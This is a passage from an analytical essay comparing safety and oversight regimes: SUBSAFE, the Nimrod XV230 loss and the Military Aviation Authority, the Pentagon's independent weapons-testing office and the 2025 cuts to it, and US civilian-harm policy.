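Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the 40 years between the start of SUBSAFE and Sullivan's testimony, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification, and the Navy had never lost a submarine that did.

To see whether luck could explain this, suppose that losses happen independently and at a steady average rate. The chance of exactly k losses is then

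P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

where λ is the number expected over the period. At the old rate, λ for 40 years is about 13.3, and the chance of one loss or none is about 1 in 40,000. The old rate is probably too high a baseline, because it includes primitive early submarines and two world wars. But if the rate had already halved by 1963, to one loss every six years, the chance would still be only about 1 percent. Submarines almost certainly did become safer.

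These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. Submarine design, propulsion and training all changed over the same decades, and there was no similar fleet without the programme for comparison. The record of certified submarines is also not conclusive. Even with an average of one loss every 13 years, there would be about a 5 percent chance of no losses in 40 years.

The loss of Scorpion, an uncertified submarine, doesn't strengthen the Navy's case either. Sullivan said the evidence indicated that she sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Her loss does show that the Navy was still sending uncertified submarines to sea five years after it lost Thresher.

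The better argument for SUBSAFE is that it deals directly with the engineering faults investigators found after the loss of Thresher, such as untested joints and a ballast system that didn't work at depth. Its audits have also caught lapses that could have led to another sinking.

### How Nimrod XV230 caught fire

XV230 was the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in mid-air during a routine mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to find out why it happened. In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) called the deaths the biggest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

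The RAF's own board of inquiry had little wreckage to examine but worked out a probable sequence of events, which the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* summarises. Fuel escaped during air-to-air refuelling, or leaked from a coupling or pipe, and collected in a bay next to one of the tanks. It then touched a duct carrying very hot air and ignited. The board also considered whether leaking hot air had damaged the fuel seals, but thought this less likely.

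Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a consultancy's summary of the review, traces the danger to design flaws introduced in three stages. The original 1969 aircraft had the hot duct, a 1979 modification extended it to serve extra cooling equipment, and a 1989 change made air-to-air refuelling a permanent feature.

The RAF had first fitted refuelling equipment to its Nimrods in a hurry. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and the Nimrods lacked the range to patrol so far south. On 13 April the Ministry of Defence asked for a refuelling system. According to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*, a Nimrod flew with a refuelling probe two weeks later, and the system had full clearance in the air by 30 April. Brice (2022), a volunteer at the RAF Museum, dates the first test flight to 30 April. He describes RAF engineers searching museums and scrapyards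 for parts, and quietly stripping plumbing from a retired British bomber on display at an American air base.

That haste is hard to fault, because Britain was at war and its fleet was heading south without enough air cover. But the hazard it created, that fuel could reach the hot duct, was still there when the RAF made the arrangement permanent in 1989. By then, engineers had had seven years since the war to remove it.

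In a speech that the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *Piper 25*, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the Nimrod fleet in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. He called this "the normalization of deviance", a term for accepting a fault as ordinary because it hasn't yet caused a disaster.

### A safety case that assumed the answer

The Nimrod's safety case gave the RAF one more good chance to find the problem. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It should list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, and show how the operator will keep the risk tolerable. The Ministry of Defence uses safety cases to manage risk throughout the life of a piece of equipment, starting at the concept stage. The military regime started in 2002, when the Nimrod had already been flying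 for more than 30 years, and was still new when the aircraft came under it.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod safety case in 2004 and 2005 with the ministry's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish", according to the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers. The Independent reported his finding that BAE had deliberately not disclosed the scale of the hazard to the ministry and had recommended further work only in vague terms. He also held the ministry substantially responsible because, as the customer, it had failed to ensure that its aircraft were safe.

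Haddon-Cave concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper care, a finding quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The conclusion seems fair because a very hot duct where fuel can collect is an obvious fire hazard to an engineer, though such claims are easier to make after a crash.

The people who prepared the document assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, called the wider problem "paper safety". He complained of obscure language, audits that covered only process, routine outsourcing to industry, and too little input from the people who operated the equipment.

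Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, distrusts safety cases, arguing that people who have to show a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and noted criticism that they can encourage a "tick-box" mentality. They thought hospitals would do better to use safety cases to explain risks than to prove to a regulator that the risks were acceptable.

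The comparison with SUBSAFE partly supports the critics. A SUBSAFE reviewer checks whether a particular joint has a signed test result, which has a clear answer. Readers of a safety case have to judge an argument, and they can miss a gap in the evidence when the document is long and confidently written. But fixed requirements work best when engineers already know how the machine can fail. For a new kind of aircraft, or an old one with three generations of modifications, engineers have to think about how the parts might interact, and preparing a good safety case makes them do so.

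### What happened to the safety staff after 1998

Haddon-Cave begins his explanation of why so many people missed the danger with a defence review in 1998. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes years of savings targets and reorganisations. The ministry's budget was to fall by 3 percent between 2000 and 2003, and planners assumed further efficiency savings of 3 percent a year. The logistics organisation, which kept the aircraft flying, had to cut its output costs by 20 percent in about five years.

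The Nimrod force had warned the ministry early. In July 1998 a team from the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported that the force was short of staff, losing experience and trying to do as much as before with fewer people and fewer working aircraft. The team's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in an official note of a meeting two months later. Haddon-Cave heard many of the same complaints from ordinary RAF staff when he visited their base ten years later.

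Over the following years, the ministry dismantled much of the system that might have acted on the warning. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and lost the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had written the report. Full airworthiness audits ended, and airworthiness became part of a wider programme that also covered health, the environment and fire. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that in the 1990s "you had to be on top of airworthiness", but by 2004 an ambitious officer had to be on top of his budget.

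The leader of the Nimrod project team had to deliver savings and organisational change, support operations in Iraq and Afghanistan, and keep old aircraft flying past 2006 because their replacement was late. He was also responsible for the safety case. He told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the leader's failures but did not excuse them.

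The ministry's loss of capacity was severe. In 2002, in the middle of the cuts, it introduced a demanding new safety-case rule while losing the engineers who could have met it.

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, disputes that 1998 was the turning point and argues that the decline began earlier. The aircraft's history gives this some support, since all three design flaws and many of the leaks date from before the cuts, when the RAF still had its Chief Engineer and its audits. The cuts help to explain why nobody found the hazard in 2005, but not why it had been there for so long. Haddon-Cave thought procurement reform was overdue in 1998 and credited the defence review with real achievements.

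### The Military Aviation Authority

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It refused to rename safety cases "risk cases", a change he had hoped would stop people from assuming that aircraft were safe. It also decided against a professional body for safety experts.

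The main result was the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which opened on 1 April 2010, less than four years after the crash. Atherton (2014), in *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)*, describes a staff of 250, about 40 percent of them civilians, under a three-star officer accountable to the defence secretary. The authority writes the rules for military flying, audits the people who must follow them and can enforce compliance. The new system also made named commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for risks to life.

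Bob Ainsworth, then defence secretary, promised that the MAA would be independent of the people who fly and maintain aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. But he left the decision to release an aircraft into service with the heads of the armed services, as Blackburn pointed out in The Spectator. Haddon-Cave had wanted the MAA to make that decision. Outside auditors checked the MAA in 2012 and 2014, as Haddon-Cave had recommended.

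Haddon-Cave wanted the authority's funds, staff and buildings to be ring-fenced, so that nobody could take them for other purposes. The MAA External Audit Panel recorded that the defence secretary agreed only in principle and promised "appropriate resources".

In 2015 the ministry placed the MAA inside a new Defence Safety Authority, together with accident investigators and the regulators for ships, nuclear systems, explosives, vehicles, fuel and fire. The MAA now reports to the defence secretary through the new authority's director general, one step further from the minister than in 2010, though belonging to a larger organisation may make its warnings harder to ignore. The authority says it remains part of the ministry and operates under a charter from the defence secretary. A later secretary could presumably rewrite that charter.

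### Through the reforms of 2025 and 2026

Britain is reorganising its defence ministry again. The reforms, announced in October 2024, put equipment purchases under a new National Armaments Director. According to the National Audit Office's *Defence reform*, they also gave the chief of the defence staff formal command of the heads of the services for the first time. The new operating model began on 1 April 2026.

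The safety authority has kept its role as the independent regulator, and this time the ministry assessed how the reorganisation might affect safety before carrying it out, an obvious precaution after Nimrod. In the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2025* (2026), the regulators welcome this but warn that the routes for raising safety problems and getting money to fix them are largely untested. They also advise caution about planned changes to the duty-holder system, which was developed in response to past accidents. On 1 September the Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 815 Element 12* (2026), a scheduled revision of part of its safety policy that also took account of the reforms.

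The authority rates its confidence in each defence organisation's safety management as substantial, moderate, limited or unsatisfactory. Of the eight organisations in its main table, five, including the Army and the Navy, got "limited", and three, including the RAF's command, got "moderate". In the same year, the MAA found weaknesses at one unit serious enough that it halted all crewed flying there, which shows that it still has real power even after its place in the hierarchy changed.

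The shortage of qualified people is more worrying. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023) listed it as one of two main concerns. Three years later, the authority called it the most significant and persistent obstacle to improvement, and warned of conditions in which "compliance is maintained on paper, but not in reality". The centres that managed ships and other equipment had found it harder to keep enough experts after the ministry's equipment organisation moved control of staff and money away from them. The organisation has since restored some senior safety posts. Open enforcement actions rose from 35 to 44 over the year, though the backlog of accident recommendations fell from 467 to 394.

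Small drones have added to the work. Many units that had never dealt with aviation rules now fly them, and some buy equipment by routes that skip the usual checks. The Defence Safety Authority found that this had brought into service equipment that did not comply with the law. But its aviation regulators had worked closely with one organisation and then issued a special clearance that let it test and field small drones quickly. This suggests that a regulator with enough staff can sometimes help a unit move faster.

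### Which differences matter

The two regimes differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

| | SUBSAFE | British military aviation before the 2006 crash | British military aviation under the MAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Signed work records, checked against fixed requirements | A safety case, outsourced to the manufacturer | Safety cases, under revised rules |
| Who checks it | The technical authority and the safety office | The project team and its adviser | The services, then the MAA |
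| Who can stop the machine | Any of three offices, before certification | The heads of the services | The heads of the services, and the MAA through enforcement |
| Staff and money | Staff cuts, then some new hiring | Years of savings targets | No firm ring-fence, and shortages of experts |
| Formal basis | A Navy letter, then a manual | Ministry rules | The defence secretary's charter |

Safety staff do not seem to need complete independence. SUBSAFE's engineers and auditors work for the Navy, often in the same command as the people they check, but they don't work for the programme manager and they can stop his submarine. The Nimrod team leader had to balance savings against safety within one job. Of all the differences, this separation of safety from programme management has the best evidence, because it bears directly on what went wrong with XV230.

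The case for giving a safety programme a narrow scope is less clear. SUBSAFE's boundary lets workers know which rules apply and makes it hard for other priorities to weaken those rules. In Britain, airworthiness lost attention when it became part of a general safety programme, and the present authority has to oversee things as different as fighter aircraft and leaking shipwrecks. However, the Nimrod fire involved fuel, hot air and refuelling equipment, and inspectors who looked at only one of those systems might have missed the danger.

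Audits evidently help only if someone has to act on them. The 1998 Nimrod report was a good audit, but officials dismissed it. The US Navy's findings in the 1980s led to a senior review because the chief engineer took them up. The latest British evidence is discouraging, as the Defence Safety Authority saw little collective action by the ministry's top safety committee in response to the authority's previous annual report.

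Protected funding doesn't explain the difference between the two cases, since SUBSAFE had none in the 1990s either. It would probably still help, because an audit office can't do much without money to employ auditors. Wartime demand may matter more. The RAF's safety system was shrinking just as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required more flying from old aircraft, whereas SUBSAFE has never had to certify submarines during a long war at sea.

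The US Navy works hard to preserve the memory of the submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963. Every year, people who work on submarines have to watch a video about her and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Naval Sea Systems Command also holds remembrance ceremonies. Yet complacency had set in by 1984, so remembering wasn't enough without people to check the work. In September 2026, Britain marked 20 years since the loss of Nimrod XV230, and an official of the armaments group told Defence Equipment & Support that the loss had been "a defining moment". Engineers who joined the Ministry of Defence after the crash can now be senior enough to run a project team.

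## The Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office

SUBSAFE works partly because the engineers who can stop a submarine do not answer to the manager who has to deliver it. In 1983 Congress required a similar separation for the Pentagon's large weapons programmes. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads an office that judges whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them in realistic conditions, and the officials who buy the weapons have no authority over it. The statute has kept the office open for more than forty years, but it did not prevent Pete Hegseth from cutting the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 in 2025.

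### Why Congress created it

Before 1983 the services tested their own weapons, and the Pentagon official who oversaw the tests worked for the under secretary in charge of weapon development, so everyone involved had a reason to want the weapons to pass. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* traces the independent testing office to M16 rifles that jammed in combat in Vietnam and to the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in tests.

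The Pentagon objected that it already had enough testers and that another office would slow programmes down. The Senate approved the office anyway, by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). The testing office had no director until 1985. That August the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the Sergeant York after realistic tests showed it was little better than existing guns.

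In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, which means shooting real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether it and its crew would survive. An Air Force colonel, James Burton, had spent years trying to get the Army to test its Bradley troop carrier this way with fuel and ammunition on board. DOT&E took over supervising live-fire tests in 1994.

### What has to happen before full production

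A major programme can begin with low-rate initial production, a small early batch, often about a tenth of the planned purchase. To go beyond that batch, it must normally complete the steps in *§4171 Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, PolicyRisk's reprint of the current law.

The director must first approve the test plan and its funding in writing. Troops then use the weapon in the field. A computer simulation on its own does not count as a test, and the manufacturer's employees may not help run the test except in support jobs they would also do in combat. Afterwards the director reports on whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". The department cannot make its final decision on full production until the defence committees in Congress have received that report.

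The report goes to Congress as well as the secretary because a secretary who is asking for billions of dollars for a weapon may not want Congress to know that the weapon breaks down. The committees must therefore get the report "in precisely the same form" as the secretary, who can attach comments but cannot edit it. The director may also speak to the secretary without anyone's clearance, so a service can't delay bad news. The president can dismiss the director but has to tell Congress why.

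The director still cannot veto production. POGO points out that even after a report describes serious deficiencies, a secretary can approve full production and Congress can pay for it, as happened with the F-35 fighter. The department can also send a weapon into use before the final decision, but the director must then report as soon as practicable. This leaves room for emergencies such as the rush to buy MRAPs.

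### A neighbouring office that had no statute

A 1995 attempt to repeal the office's statute failed, but Congress has amended it many times, not always in the office's favour. The amendment history in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* shows that in 1993 Congress removed a sentence under which the director reported personally to the defence secretary. A year later it gave the director the right to speak to the secretary directly. In 2016 Congress set the director's annual report to expire in January 2021. It postponed that date twice, then removed the expiry date in 2021.

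The Pentagon's office for developmental testing was less secure than DOT&E. Developmental tests check whether prototypes meet their technical specifications while engineers are still designing the weapon. The law allows DOT&E only to advise on these tests, so a separate office on the secretary's staff supervised them. That office had no statute comparable to DOT&E's, and the department all but eliminated it in 1999.

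Over the following decade, more programmes reached their operational tests with faults that engineers should have found much earlier. In 2008 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, linked the trend partly to the loss of people who did developmental testing. Congress restored the office by statute in 2009. Of the two offices, the department nearly abolished the one it could close without asking Congress, though two offices are a very small sample.

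### Whether the tests are worth the delay

Programme managers have long complained that DOT&E demands tests that cost too much and take too long. They have a strong reason to object, because the law makes each programme pay for its own operational tests. This puts them among the concentrated losers that Patashnik warned about.

GAO has looked at the complaint more than once. In the late 1990s it reviewed the testing of 13 weapons and found that the office's involvement had made the tests more thorough and realistic. It credited this largely to the director's independence and ability to report directly to Congress. In 2015 it reported that the office's oversight had caused few significant disputes with programmes and only limited increases in cost and schedule. GAO could not measure in either review how much the department saved by finding faults early, and the argument can't be settled without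 that figure.

The critics are right that the department often tests badly. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's policies for most weapons spending did not require programmes to involve testers early, or to test in quick, repeated rounds while a design could still change. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. But GAO's remedy for slow testing is to involve testers earlier, which requires having testers available.

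The Army's new infantry rifle, the XM7, shows what an operational test can add. A soldier carries 140 rounds for it, compared with 210 for the old rifle. Even if its computerised sight, new ammunition and suppressor each meet their specifications, only a trial with whole squads can show whether they fight better with the new rifle. According to POGO, a recent DOT&E annual report found that the XM7 with its sight was unlikely to complete a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure.

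### The memorandum of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered an immediate reorganisation of the office. He cut the civilian staff, eliminated all but one of the office's senior executive posts and ended its contractor support within seven days. In a memorandum quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. He estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

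There is a serious case for some of this, because a central office can duplicate the work of the services' own test teams, and the Marines' wait for MRAPs showed the harm delay can do. Announcing his overhaul of purchasing in November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But the risk that a weapon will fail in the field is an operational risk, and the department uses operational tests to find it before a war.

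The Pentagon has not published an analysis to support the cuts or the savings. It told Warren in August 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had been involved in the internal review. The law requires the Pentagon to study the likely effects before cutting its civilian workforce. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the Pentagon did not do so consistently in 2025, when it shed over 78,000 civilians, about a tenth of the total.

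### Counting the people

News reports have described the same cut to the office as "more than half", as 74 percent, and as a drop from 126 posts to 30. The figures differ mainly because some reports count posts and others count people.

| Number | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones | May 2025 |
| 106 | Civilian posts with somebody in them | May 2025 |
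| 94 | 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to a defence official | Before the memorandum |
| 30 | Authorised civilian posts | June 2025 |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts | January 2026 |

GAO reports a fall from 126 posts to 30, which is 76 percent, or 72 percent if measured against the 106 posts that were filled. The official's count of 94 comes from Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. Without the military staff, that count is 82, which is 24 fewer than GAO's 106. Civilians who had already agreed to resign might explain the gap, but that is a guess. GAO's numbers are the best guide to the loss of civilian capacity because they compare the same kind of post before and after.

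Even the staffing figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit published on 30 June, need some care. The breakdown by unit matches the totals for June 2025 (30 posts) and January 2026 (45), but for May 2025 it adds up to only 89, less than the total, perhaps because it omits units that the reorganisation abolished. Military Times puts the recovery to 45 posts in September 2025, four months earlier than GAO's table.

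The recovery was uneven. The cyber unit had ten posts before the cuts, five in June 2025 and nine by January 2026. The land warfare unit fell from 19 posts to four and had regained only one by then. This may be a sensible choice of priorities, but land warfare includes the Army's new rifle.

### Counting the programmes

DOT&E keeps an oversight list of the programmes whose tests it supervises. According to GAO, the list held between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. It fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

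GAO's table shows that the office had 173 programmes left on its list after the removals. Breaking Defense reported 173 as the number in May 2025, before the office removed 90, which would have left only 83. POGO counted a drop of 99, from 251 to 152, because it included only programmes that the office had marked for operational testing. A programme can lose that mark and stay on the list for live-fire testing, as the Army's XM7 rifle did. The Army may still test the rifle in the field, but the office no longer has to approve the plan or judge the result.

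Hegseth's cuts don't account for every removal. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or been cancelled, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. The ordinary reasons probably can't explain the whole drop, though. Programmes also finished testing, merged or were cancelled between 2021 and 2024, but the office added enough new ones in those years to keep the list steady.

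Even with a shorter list of programmes, each person had more work. The office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post in fiscal 2024 and almost six after the cuts. With 45 posts, it would have about four. These ratios are rough because they include administrative staff and leave out military officers and contractors, but the loss of the contractors made the real increase in workload larger than the ratios suggest.

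### What GAO found, and what it didn't

GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the office gained a technical director and a unit for space and strategic warfare. But GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, said they were now responsible for more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They had noticeable gaps in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and defences against it.

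The office's problems grew when a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses was stopped. The institute, a non-profit research centre, employed many of the office's analysts and managed its raw test data. For about two months, action officers taking over programmes from departed colleagues had trouble getting the data. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes.

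The loss of senior posts was less visible but may last longer. The civilian deputy directors had held roughly the same rank as two-star generals, which helped when they told a service that its weapon wasn't ready. They had also provided continuity when administrations and directors changed. Action officers without supervisory rank now do the deputies' work on top of their own. Amy Henninger, the current director, told GAO that she was trying to turn the action officers' jobs into more senior supervisory posts.

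GAO reports a greater risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. It does not identify any weapon that reached them with a fault because of the cuts. The warning comes from the remaining action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in getting their colleagues back. The lack of a confirmed failure is weak evidence either way, because barely a year had passed and the danger is that such faults will go unrecorded.

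### Fast-track programmes

In 2015 Congress created the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and equipment that the department can field within about five years. Programmes on it skip many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

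The statute lets the director bring any programme under oversight by treating it as a major one, but does not require the director to do so. Military Times therefore goes slightly too far in describing fast-track programmes as outside the office's formal mandate. At her confirmation hearing in July 2025, Henninger declined to promise that she would continue the office's practice of adding programmes at Congress's request.

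Congress went further in the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which required the secretary to set up an alternative testing pathway. Programmes on this pathway can enter full production without completing the operational test that the law otherwise requires. It covers programmes that the secretary designates and new programmes for software and related hardware, which probably include a good deal of military AI. The services design the tests, and DOT&E cannot demand a particular plan or approve one in advance.

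DOT&E gets unrestricted access to the raw test data for programmes it oversees and must judge them throughout the programme's life. This could work better than one large trial for software that changes every month, because the trial's results quickly go out of date. But it also requires analysts who can work through a constant flow of data, and the office has just lost most of its civilian posts and, for a time, its contractors.

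### The missing reports

In a statement accompanying its 2026 spending law, Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had still not delivered the report in May 2026. In June it was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

On 30 July 2026 Henninger removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from the office's public website, and reading them now requires a Pentagon access card. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The worry has some basis, because AI systems are good at combining scattered information. But the reports had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copied them. The public will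 lose most from not being able to read new reports.

Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, urging him to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. They asked 26 questions, including who had produced the savings estimate and whether the services or contractors had helped decide which programmes to remove from the oversight list, and requested answers by 26 August. The department does not appear to have answered publicly, and the reports were still behind the login at the end of the month, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

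If the director of the office sends Congress a restricted report, the office's statute requires that Congress also get a version free of any controls on who may see it. The statute doesn't mention a website, though Military Times treats online publication as a legal duty. Lawmakers tightened the wording in 2022, after a dispute over restricted reporting. Defense News' *Censoring weapons tests risks troops’ lives, says Warren* (2022) reported that the acting director at the time had put details of more than 20 programmes only in a restricted version for Congress and the department. The next annual report is due by 31 January 2027.

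### What the statute protected

The wording of the law explains most of what Hegseth could and could not do.

| What the statute says | What happened from May 2025 |
|---|---|
| A director of operational testing exists, independent of the officials who buy weapons | Unchanged |
| The director must approve test plans for major programmes and report before full production | Still in force, except on the new testing pathway |
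| The director may bring other programmes under oversight | Still in force, but the list shrank by about a third |
| The office must have "sufficient" staff, with no number given | Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 |
| Congress must receive an unrestricted version of a restricted annual report | Unchanged, but the public lost access to past reports |

The law already required the secretary to provide sufficient staff when Hegseth signed his memorandum. It set no minimum, so a secretary who thinks 30 people are enough can claim to be obeying it, and Congress has to prove otherwise. In December 2025 Congress added that the secretary's budget request must also be "sufficient" and that he must make enough money available for outside research centres, but it still set no minimum. Warren and Norcross say the department is not meeting these requirements.

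Congress could make the law more exact. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough control over the office's staffing and senior posts. It also asked whether the department should have its own store of test data, so that testers don't lose access to data again if a contract is stopped. Congress would usually make such changes through the NDAA, and the 2027 bill is unfinished.

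## Rules to reduce civilian harm

In December 2022 Congress wrote the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the Pentagon's main office for protecting civilians in war, into law. The U.S. Code requires only that the defence secretary "shall operate" the centre, whereas the law on the weapons-testing office requires "sufficient" staff. The secretary therefore decides how many people work at the centre, and during 2025 the number fell from 40 to nine. The centre was part of a larger system that the department began building in 2022, using ideas that commanders in Afghanistan had tried more than a decade earlier.

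### Restraint in Afghanistan

In August 2008 an American air strike on the Afghan village of Azizabad killed about 90 civilians, by the United Nations' count. The next month General David McKiernan, who led the NATO force in Afghanistan, issued a directive tightening the rules for air strikes and house searches. His headquarters also set up a small cell to track civilian casualties. In July 2009 his successor, General Stanley McChrystal, went further, telling troops to avoid bombing houses that might hold civilians and to withdraw instead if they could do so safely. Both men had practical as well as moral motives, since under counterinsurgency doctrine, killing civilians was expected to help insurgents recruit.

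The UN attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and foreign forces in 2008 and 440 in 2010, a fall of 47 percent, although the foreign force had roughly doubled. Deaths from air strikes fell from 552 to 171. Total civilian deaths still rose from 2,118 to 2,777, because the insurgents killed many more people. Other tactics changed over the same two years, but the steepest fall was in deaths from air strikes, which the directives restricted.

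The effect on soldiers is harder to establish. American deaths rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but troop numbers had roughly tripled and many of the new troops went to the most violent provinces. Soldiers complained that the rules restricted them too much. In September 2009 officers at a headquarters held back artillery support from a unit trapped at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, and five Americans died. Investigators blamed negligent leadership at the headquarters, though many soldiers blamed the rules. Some evidence suggests that restraint also protected troops. Luke Condra and three colleagues estimated in 2010 that a typical incident in which NATO forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six extra attacks in the same district over the next six weeks.

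### Why the department had to start again

The Afghan rules were a single commander's orders for that war, and the headquarters that had applied them closed in 2014. That year the United States began bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria under a different headquarters, with few Americans on the ground to visit bombed sites. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, wrote its own policies on civilian casualties in 2016 and 2018. In 2021 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the command's units applied the requirements inconsistently, so its casualty reports might contain errors and omissions. Other commands had their own practices or none. Allam writes in *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* that the department had no standard framework until 2022.

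In 2018, after the first Trump administration moved to loosen the rules of engagement, Congress required the Pentagon to appoint a senior civilian to oversee policy on civilian casualties (The Washington Times, 2018). In January 2020 an official ordered work on a department-wide instruction, which took almost four years to appear.

A mistaken drone strike and press investigations finally pushed the US Defense Department to act. On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone struck a car that analysts had linked to the Islamic State. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the strike "righteous". Within two weeks The New York Times had identified the driver as an aid worker, and the department then admitted its mistake. Later that year the newspaper published long investigations of the air war in Iraq and Syria, based partly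 on the military's casualty files.

Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, ordered an action plan in January 2022 and released it that August. It set 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be finished by the end of September 2025. The department had known about most of the problems for years. The DoD Inspector General (2026) traces much of the plan to nine earlier studies, and GAO found that the plan took up 61 of their 68 recommendations.

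Statutes require only some parts of the new system: the senior civilian official, a policy on civilian casualties and the centre. Instruction 3000.17, which the under secretary for policy issued in December 2023, is the policy required by the 2018 law. A later under secretary can replace the instruction, but the department must still have such a policy. The other parts, including a steering committee, specialists at the regional commands and a shared database, came from Austin's plan, and any successor could drop them.

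### One strike, as the plan intended

Suppose analysts propose to bomb a building they take for a militia headquarters. Specialists in civilian harm would first study who else uses it. In the radio report *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), Bowman describes them watching people come and go, to tell a headquarters from a school, and asking whether a smaller bomb would do. A "red team", whose job is to argue against the majority view, would look for signs that the analysts had misread the evidence. The specialists could only advise the commander, who decided whether to strike.

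If someone later reported civilian deaths, the command would carry out an initial review and pass a plausible report to a civilian harm assessment cell. The cell would collect strike videos, intelligence and outside accounts, and judge whether it was more likely than not that the strike had harmed civilians. The commander could also order a formal investigation. If the military was responsible, officials were expected to acknowledge the harm and could offer money to the injured or to the families of the dead. The 2018 law, which Justia reprints, calls for common standards for acknowledging harm and offering payments. The case would then go into the database, which the centre could use to look for patterns and adjust training.

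Much of this was unfinished when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to the DoD Inspector General, the Joint Staff had not defined how certain a commander must be about a target's identity, and had set no minimum standard for assessments. Few commands had practised running a cell. Users who tested the database found it unusable, although its launch was still planned for October. The steering committee did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024, and some entries listed only "combatant commands". In February 2025 the inspector general judged none of the objectives complete and most of them "mostly complete" (seven in the report's main text, six in its appendix).

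In 2024 GAO also advised the department to set goals for the plan's effect and ways to measure it, but the department refused. When the plan's opponents arrived a year later, its defenders had little evidence beyond testimony that it worked.

### An order that nobody signed

Stars and Stripes (2025) reported a first-day order to plan the centre's "disestablishment", which needed Congress's approval. In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the head of the Army each sent Hegseth proposals to shrink or eliminate the centre. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the instruction.

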